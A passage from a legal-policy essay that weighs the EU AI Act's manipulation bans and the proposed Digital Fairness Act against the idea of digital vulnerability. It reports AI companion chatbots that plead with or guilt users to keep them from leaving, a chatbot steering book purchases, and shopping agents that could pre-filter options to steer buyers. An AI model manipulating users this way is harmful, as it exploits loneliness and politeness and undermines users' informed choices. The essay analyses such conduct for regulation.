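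However, the Commission does not count a system's manipulative behaviour as purposeful if it is "merely incidental" and the company has taken appropriate measures against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. The guidelines do not explain how to tell incidental manipulation from the kind a model has learned. In practice, investigators would probably ask whether the company tested its system for manipulation, acted on what it found, and could have foreseen the harm. These are questions about negligence, which Helberger and colleagues wanted to keep out of the law. Their prediction about intent looks wrong so far, but their broader fear that fault would return was partly justified.

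The exploitation ban doesn't contain the word "purposefully", but a company's knowledge can also matter there. In the Commission's example, an AI system trained on biased data accidentally puts poor people at a disadvantage. This doesn't automatically count as exploitation, but it does if the company knows that the system unlawfully discriminates against them and is likely to cause them significant harm, and fails to correct it.

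All of this is the Commission's opinion. The guidelines do not bind anyone, and the Court of Justice could read "purposefully" more strictly.

### Whose behaviour, and how much distortion?

The manipulation ban covers a technique only if it appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. The exploitation ban requires a material distortion of behaviour but no proof of impaired decision-making. The European Commission says this is because children and other protected people are already less able to make informed decisions.

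The Commission borrows its test for distortion from the UCPD, asking how a technique would affect the average individual in the targeted group. This seems to bring back the standard that Helberger and colleagues consider unrealistic. But the Commission says authorities may examine the effect on a specific person where the average individual is difficult to use as a standard, for instance because the manipulation is highly personalised. A chatbot that writes a different message for every user is an obvious candidate for this exception, since there is no single message for an average person to respond to.

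The Commission distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion mainly by openness. Recommendations based on a customer's preferences are persuasion if the algorithm is transparent and she can control it. It is manipulation if a system secretly reads her emotions and offers her more expensive products when she is most likely to buy. This second example fits Helberger and colleagues' concept of digital vulnerability, because the customer has a dispositional vulnerability and the seller waits for the moment to trigger it.

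The ban doesn't cover ordinary advertising. Recital 29, part of the Act's preamble, states that common and legitimate commercial practices that comply with the law are not in themselves harmful manipulation. The Commission goes further and treats compliance with data protection and consumer law as a sign of lawful persuasion. This is somewhat circular, because if the UCPD is too weak to deal with digital vulnerability, as Helberger and colleagues argue, a company can cite its compliance with a weak law as evidence that it isn't manipulating anyone.

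### Significant harm

Harm is the hardest condition for most commercial practices to meet. The final text improved on the draft by recognising financial harm, but it also added a requirement that the harm be significant.

The Act does not define significant harm. The European Commission proposes weighing how severe and intense the harm is, whether it accumulates, whether it lasts or can be reversed, how many people it affects, and how vulnerable they are. It counts serious injury, suicide and the destruction of property as significant, but not bruises or temporary discomfort. Its examples of financial harm include fraudulent products, predatory loans advertised to people in desperate need, and investment schemes that cost older people their savings.

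Many small losses apparently do not add up to a significant one. The number of victims is relevant, but the Commission also insists that the effects on individuals "should be always material and significant in each case". A game that manipulated ten million adults into spending three euros each would collect €30 million without significantly harming any player. The bookselling chatbot in Salvi and colleagues' experiment would also fall outside the ban, since an unsuitable book costs a reader only a few dollars.

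Consumer law has no such threshold. The UCPD prohibits a misleading or aggressive practice if it is likely to make the average consumer take a transactional decision (one about buying, paying for, keeping or using a product) that she would not otherwise have taken. The Commission acknowledges the difference and stresses that both laws can apply to the same conduct. In other respects the AI Act is broader than the UCPD, because it also protects people who are not acting as consumers and covers harm to health as well as financial harm.

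There is a reasonable case for making harm part of the test. In *Who is vulnerable to deceptive design patterns?* (2024), Rossi, Carli and colleagues describe two dimensions of vulnerability to dark patterns: how susceptible a person is to the design and how severely the result harms her. They reject both a fixed list of weak groups and a universal account that hides the differences between people. Losing €50 may be a nuisance to one customer and a serious problem for another. The Commission's factors can account for this difference because they include the affected person's vulnerability. But Rossi and colleagues treat severity as something to assess, whereas Article 5 makes it a threshold below which the ban does not apply.

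### A companion chatbot's goodbye

The companion apps that pressed departing users to stay are a useful test of the bans, because researchers have measured the effect of particular messages. The apps are AI systems, so they meet the first condition.

The technique probably qualifies too. Saying "one more thing" exploits the user's curiosity, and pleading exploits her politeness. A chatbot's claim that it will suffer if she leaves may also be deceptive. The operator could reply that the model learned to produce such messages by accident, a possibility that De Freitas and colleagues leave open. But one of the six apps they tested produced none, which suggests that companies can avoid them. An operator that had never checked for them would have trouble showing that it took appropriate preventive measures.

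Distortion is more doubtful, because the experiment showed that the messages delayed people, but not that people lost the ability to make an informed decision. A delay of a minute or so is weak evidence for the argument that they were aware of the pressure and unable to resist it.

On present evidence, the case then fails on harm, at least for adults. The European Commission gives two examples of companion apps. One uses emotional cues to make people dependent on it, potentially leading to suicidal behaviour, and illustrates significant psychological harm. The other has a humanlike design that merely makes users more engaged, without a likelihood of serious harm, unhealthy attachment or dependency, and is outside the ban. A longer goodbye belongs with the second example. To treat it like the first, an authority would need evidence about months of use, for example that users lost sleep, withdrew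 from other people or repeatedly tried to quit. The harm need not have happened yet, and the Commission accepts that psychological harm can build up slowly. Kirk and colleagues found that, over four weeks, people grew sadder at the end of conversations, which is relevant but falls well short of significant harm.

The case would be much stronger if the user were a child, because the exploitation ban lists age and the authority would not have to prove that the child's decision-making was impaired. The Commission gives the example of a system that simulates emotions, encourages unhealthy attachment in children and manipulates how long they stay. It also considers some risks acceptable for adults but unacceptable for children. The same goodbye might therefore be illegal when used on a lonely fourteen-year-old but legal when used on a lonely forty-year-old man, even though it works on both because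 they are lonely.

### A narrow ban that nobody had enforced

Leiser (2024), who studies deceptive design, called for more precise definitions in Article 5 and for broader protection. The Regulatory Review's *Protecting Consumers from the Dark* summarises Leiser's argument that the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, prohibits superficial dark patterns, but that existing laws may miss deceptive designs deeper in a system. Leiser thought the AI Act could fill this gap, but not as it was then worded. The final text broadens protection somewhat by including manipulative and deceptive techniques, but it adds little precision because it defines neither term.

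The European Commission defends a narrow reading on the grounds that violations of the prohibitions interfere the most with other people's freedom and lead to the highest fines. A company that could be fined 7% of its turnover ought to be able to know beforehand what is forbidden, which would be difficult if the ban covered every weakness a customer might have. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (2026), a think tank, also defends fixed categories in the reform of consumer law. It argues that the EU already has a mature framework based on legally relevant characteristics of vulnerability.

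Helberger and colleagues could accept much of the case for a narrow AI Act. They do not consider a dispositional vulnerability unfair until someone exploits it, and they wanted consumer law to contain the general rule against exploitation. A ban restricted to severe cases does not undermine that plan unless legislators treat it as a substitute for the general rule.

Sax and Helberger returned to the subject when the Act was almost finished, in *Digital Vulnerability and Manipulation in the Emerging Digital Framework* (2024), a chapter in BEUC's *Digital Fairness for Consumers* (2024). The collection examines the AI Act alongside the Digital Services Act and the UCPD. Its main complaint about enforcement is that providers of complex AI systems know far more about them than anyone else does. The researchers consider enforcement "near-impossible without changes to the burden of proof". They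 also want companies to have duties over how they design their systems, including those they use for optimisation.

The complaint applies well to Article 5. An authority has to link a technique to a distorted decision, and that decision to significant harm. The best evidence is often in the company's own records of what it tested and how users responded. De Freitas and colleagues didn't need such records because anyone can open a companion app, say goodbye and see how it responds. It is much harder for outsiders to study an offer that only one customer sees, at a moment chosen for her.

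National market surveillance authorities enforce the bans, and anyone with grounds to suspect a violation may complain to them. The authorities have had the power to act since 2 August 2025. About half a year later, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any enforcement or other regulatory action under Article 5. It also found that responsibility was widely spread, sometimes with different authorities in the same country enforcing different prohibitions.

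*Civil Law Remedies as Tools for Regulatory Guidance and Enforcement*, which uses online betting advertisements as its case study, argues that public authorities lack the capacity to deal with the exploitation of vulnerable people. It proposes that victims bring civil claims, preferably together, and takes Spain's 1908 law against usury as a model. Regulators could learn from the judgments what exploitation means in practice. Victims would still have difficulty proving their case, and they would have less power than a regulator to demand a company's records.

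## Has EU consumer law adopted the idea?

The EU has partly adopted the idea, but so far only in a draft law. On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act (DFA), a regulation that would replace the UCPD and add rules for digital practices. In the proposal, the Commission accepts that a person's circumstances can make them vulnerable. The DFA would ban manipulative interfaces whoever the user is, but it would keep the average-consumer standard and would not restrict most profiling of adults.

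### What the reformers asked for

Helberger and colleagues wanted to change the UCPD's general clause, the rule against practices that fall short of professional diligence and distort consumers' behaviour. In 2021 they also proposed a new entry for the directive's blacklist, an annex of practices that are unfair in all circumstances. The entry would have banned companies from using psychographic profiles, which describe traits such as personality and values, to put people under emotional or social pressure.

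Sax and Helberger restated the programme in a policy brief shortly before the Commission's proposal. In *Digital Fairness Act*, Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) propose replacing professional diligence with "digital professional diligence" and making clear that exploiting digital vulnerability breaches it. They also propose widening the definition of a commercial practice to cover every influence, design and interaction that a consumer meets online.

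They also want to change the burden of proof, but they describe the change in two ways. In a passage they quote from an earlier article, a trader must explain itself and disclose evidence once something indicates an unfair practice. In their own list of demands, traders must demonstrate that their designs do not exploit vulnerability at all. The duty to explain is easier to defend, because a company that has run an A/B test can hand over the results, but few companies could prove that they exploit nobody.

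In its checklist *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), BEUC also called for an updated definition of the average consumer. It supported fairness by design as well. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*, this principle would require companies to assess the risks to consumers while developing a product and build in protection from the start.

The 2026 brief goes further than the 2022 article, which focused on the exploitation of weaknesses to distort particular choices. In the brief, Albert and colleagues argue that rules about individual decisions cannot be enough, because companies whose revenue depends on engagement always have a reason to wear users down. They want a ban on "hostile and unfair design" that subjects users to a provider's commercial interests. Such a ban would be difficult to apply because nearly every commercial product serves its provider's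 interests in some way, whereas a court can examine whether a particular message kept a user from leaving.

### Compass Banca and the case for a smaller reform

In their report for CERRE, Busch and colleagues see no need for a fundamental revision of the concept of the average consumer. They would instead write recent case law into the statute. The main case is *Compass Banca* (C-646/22), which the Court of Justice decided in November 2024.

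Compass Banca, an Italian lender, offered personal loans together with unrelated insurance policies. Italy's competition authority considered this aggressive because customers might wrongly believe they needed the policy to get the loan. On appeal, an Italian court asked the Court of Justice whether the legal concept of the average consumer should reflect research on the limits of human rationality.

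The Court of Justice kept the average consumer as its standard, but accepted that cognitive biases can impair that consumer's decisions. A bias does not by itself make a practice unfair. The practice must be shown to have materially distorted the average consumer's behaviour in the particular situation. The court also held that offering a loan together with an unrelated insurance policy is not always unfair.

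Codifying the judgment would therefore make the legal model of the average consumer more realistic without making unfairness much easier to prove. An authority can test a fixed sales script on volunteers, but it cannot easily test an offer that software made to one customer. So the dispute over the average consumer matters less than it seems to unless the burden of proof also changes.

Trade associations want to concentrate on existing law. In a joint statement reported in EUbusiness' *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), three retail associations asked legislators to focus on effective enforcement and genuine gaps, and to spare compliant businesses unnecessary burdens. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership says new rules would fragment the law when the EU is trying to simplify it, and notes that data protection law already gives children special protection. *Protecting Vulnerable Consumers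 Online* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, similarly reserves "special attention" for vulnerable consumers.

Enforcement is weak, partly because of how the law is worded. A 2022 Commission study found at least one dark pattern on 97% of the websites and apps most popular with EU consumers, according to BEUC's *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* (2026). Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser to European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, concedes in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026) that existing law often already prohibits deceptive design. She argues that regulators have achieved little because they must make a complex assessment of unfairness each time.

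People who want more change also object to the concept because a law that protects decisions leaves untouched the value that companies extract from users' data and attention. Someone who scrolls happily for three hours without being manipulated still supplies both, and the platform earns money from them. EDRi's *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026) makes part of this complaint and calls for a "structural fairness duty" and for features that encourage people to spend time or money to be off by default. The objection is correct about the concept's limits, since Anderson's definition concerns influence that a person cannot prevent. But deciding what companies owe that user would require a theory of who deserves the proceeds, and digital vulnerability was never meant to provide one.

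### What the proposal keeps from the UCPD

According to the explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the proposal carries over the substance of the general clause, the rules on misleading and aggressive practices, and the existing blacklist. It also covers offline trade. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* that the text still distinguishes in places between average and vulnerable consumers. BEUC's request for a new benchmark has therefore largely failed.

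The memorandum's list of new substantive rules includes dark patterns, personalisation and addictive design, but not a reversed burden of proof or a general duty of fairness by design. The proposal instead reduces the problem of proof by adding specific obligations. *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) explains that any breach of the new chapter on digital fairness would automatically be unfair under Article 5(4)(c). An authority would have to prove the breach, but would not have to argue separately about professional diligence and the average consumer's reaction. This helps most with designs visible on the screen and least with personalised offers.

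The change from a directive to a regulation also partly meets the retailers' demand for enforcement, because a regulation applies directly in every member state and the Commission can enforce only provisions that apply directly. At present, the Commission only coordinates national authorities' work on large cross-border infringements. Under a parallel proposal, it could investigate these infringements itself. It could also fine a company up to 6% of its annual worldwide turnover, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026).

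### Two readings of Article 5(3)

The new Article 5(3) replaces the UCPD's "infirmity" with disability, keeps age and credulity, and adds any specific misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". The drafters took the addition from the UCPD's Article 9(c), which helps courts decide whether a practice is aggressive.

Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the change because it recognises that vulnerability can result from personal circumstances as well as from membership of a category. If legislators adopt it, Ondrejová's argument that the list is closed will no longer hold, and a recently bereaved woman of forty, for example, could count as vulnerable whatever her health.

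Domínguez de Olazábal objects to the wording under the heading "Apparently, being vulnerable is no longer enough". Tiredness, money worries or loneliness can change how someone responds to commercial pressure, and companies can infer these states from behaviour and adapt to them. Many of these states are too ordinary to count as grave. For example, a shopping app's midnight offer to a tired man may be very well timed, even though his judgment may be only slightly worse than it was at noon.

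Both readings are sound, because the new wording covers more kinds of vulnerability but requires them to be serious. It still differs considerably from digital vulnerability, because Helberger and colleagues locate the source of the problem in the environment, whereas Article 5(3) still requires something unusual about the consumer. A persuasion profile can give a seller power over a healthy, contented customer with good judgment. She is dispositionally vulnerable, but she has suffered no misfortune and the law would still treat her as an average consumer.

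### A ban on manipulative interfaces

Article 10 comes closer to the idea because it applies regardless of who the consumer is. It prohibits traders from designing, organising or operating online interfaces in ways likely to deceive or manipulate consumers or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. Most of this wording comes from the Digital Services Act, but that law's version binds only online platforms and excludes practices that the UCPD or data protection law covers. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out that Article 10 would apply to every trader with an online interface.

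The article also uses the word "manipulate", which Helberger and colleagues had feared would bring back questions of intent. But the test in Article 10 is what an interface is "likely" to do, so a company could not easily defend a design by saying that its software had found the design and nobody had meant harm. The article does not require an AI system and, unlike the AI Act, it does not require significant harm. A company that optimised a checkout page through A/B tests could break this rule even if each customer lost only a euro.

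A new part of the blacklist bans ten deceptive designs outright, including fake notifications, deliberately complicated ways of refusing, and repeated attempts to make people reverse their decisions. An inspector can find these familiar tricks by using the website. They have little in common with the pressure based on psychographic profiles that the 2021 report proposed blacklisting.

The Commission could add further designs through delegated acts, which are quicker than amending the law and so suit interfaces that keep changing. Sibony and colleagues would extend this power to the whole blacklist, since unfair practices develop offline too. The power may exceed a constitutional limit, because the EU treaties reserve the essential elements of a law for the legislature, and an outright ban could be one of them.

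### Personalised advertising and prices

Article 12 of the proposal departs furthest from the data-driven part of the idea. It bans advertising based on profiling when the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor, or when the advertising uses sensitive data, such as data about health or sexual orientation. The preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment included a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, but Article 12 does not.

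Advertisers could therefore still sort adults by other characteristics. *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist* (Meineck, 2026) includes poor people, compulsive shoppers and people who think of themselves as losers among its examples. The ban would also not cover a profile of the sales techniques that work on someone if the profile contained no sensitive data. A Commission official told journalists that personalised advertising remains a lawful business model. Using a profile to exploit a grave personal crisis might still break the general clause, but an authority would have to build the case from the beginning.

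The weak evidence for individual profiling, such as Hackenburg's, partly supports this restraint. However, the omitted ban was on exploiting vulnerabilities, and experiments that measure average effects provide little evidence about someone an advertiser has targeted because she can't stop shopping.

Article 13 bars traders from personalising prices through profiling in a way that is reasonably likely to cause harm if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. Neither article requires traders to collect more data to find this out. This protects privacy, but it also helps companies that optimise without asking why a method works. Software may raise prices for customers who behave in a certain way without anyone at the company learning that many of them are in distress.

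Under Article 15 of the proposal, companies may not sell loot boxes, which are paid virtual surprises, to minors, and must let other players turn them off. They also may not offer minors games that withhold progress until the player pays. Meineck finds it strange that the proposal protects certain vulnerable adults from harmful personalised prices but not from these mechanisms. An adult playing Pokémon Go would gain little, because a limited-time event with discounted incubators is neither a personalised price nor obviously a loot box.

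### Addictive features and an off switch

According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), two proposals from autumn 2026 are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. One is the DFA, and the other is the KIDS Act, proposed in September, which would ban addictive design features for children.

For adults, the DFA's Article 17 mainly requires an off switch for features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use, such as autoplay, endless scrolling, streaks that reward people for returning every day, and certain interactions with AI. The proposal treats continuing to use a service as a transactional decision, so the law could protect someone who loses an evening to an app without spending any money. The Commission estimates that the reforms would prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including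 the value of lost time.

The Commission considered having these features off by default for everyone, but rejected this partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen argued that many adults like some of the features, such as streaks in exercise or language-learning apps, and that the switch would have to be very visible. Busch and colleagues had also warned in their report that intrusive rules could push vulnerable users towards less safe services.

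If streaks were off by default, people who like them could still switch them on, so Virkkunen's example doesn't rule out an opt-in. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of those who supported EU action on addictive design preferred an opt-in, though people who answer consultations are not a representative sample. A better argument against an opt-in is that users might face repeated requests to switch features on. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, has the same concern about the opt-out and predicts another "stupid cookie banner".

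Research on choice architecture gives the critics the stronger case. Defaults influence people because many never change them. As with consent screens, the company that profits from a feature would also design the page for turning it off. Article 10 would forbid a deceptive settings page, but even a page that complied would protect only users who looked for it.

### When the buyer is software

Some consumers now let AI agents search and pay on their behalf. Christoph Busch, who co-wrote the CERRE report, considers the proposal's rules on shopping agents especially important. In *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), a collection of experts' reactions, he explains that the rules are meant to keep consumers in control of automated purchases. They would fill a gap, because neither the Digital Services Act nor the AI Act regulates such agents. The proposal would also require transparency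 about these agents.

Control over the final purchase may not be enough. The chatbot in Salvi and colleagues' bookshop steered people even though they made the final choice themselves. An agent instructed to sell could draw up a slanted shortlist and then ask for approval. The buyer would formally control each purchase, but she would be judging options that the agent had already filtered. Sibony and colleagues leave open whether the proposal protects consumers well enough in this area.

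### The companion chatbot under the new rules

Companion apps that send pleading messages to departing users would face greater legal risk under the DFA than under the AI Act. Article 10 of the DFA, unlike the AI Act, does not require significant harm. Continued use also counts as a transactional decision, so a delay in leaving the app is itself relevant. De Freitas and colleagues measured this delay in ordinary adults, which makes their experiment useful evidence about the average consumer.

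An operator could argue that a chatbot's sentence is content, not part of an interface. This argument seems weak, because in a conversation the reply to a goodbye has the same function as a button, but a court would have to decide. The blacklist might apply if the chatbot sends more than one message urging the user to stay, since it prohibits repeated attempts to reverse a decision. Many of the farewells in the study were single messages, and for those an authority would need the general rule in Article 10.

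Article 17 offers another route. Eastmoney's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), which summarises press reports on a leaked draft, describes rules for AI systems that use simulated relationships to prolong interaction. If the "certain AI interactions" in the published text cover the same systems, a companion app would have to let users switch the feature off. It is unclear how this would work when the simulated relationship is the product's whole appeal. A setting that stops the chatbot from pleading at the end of a conversation would be simple, but switching off the affection that makes the plea effective might leave little of the product.

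The operator could use the off switch as a defence, arguing that a user who left the feature on had accepted it. Domínguez de Olazábal wants legislators to clarify that an off switch does not excuse manipulation that the other articles prohibit. This clarification would help a lonely forty-year-old man more than Article 5(3) would, because under that article his loneliness would count only if it were grave enough to impair his judgment.

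### The proposal in Parliament and Council

The Digital Fairness Act was still a draft in early December 2026. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must agree on a text, and neither had taken a position when the Commission published its proposal. The regulation would apply twelve months after entering into force and, under the current timetable, would be fully binding by 2030.

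BEUC supports the proposal, and some members of Parliament want it to go further. When the consumer protection committee discussed the reform two days before publication, Christel Schaldemose, a Social Democrat, said that most people can be deceived online and everyone is at risk. The liberal Jeannette Baljeu made a similar point. Van Sparrentak, who will negotiate for the Greens, called the opt-out for addictive features a potential "historic mistake". Members who share these views could propose an opt-in or restore the ban on advertising that exploits vulnerabilities. The Commission's own impact assessment already contains arguments for that ban.
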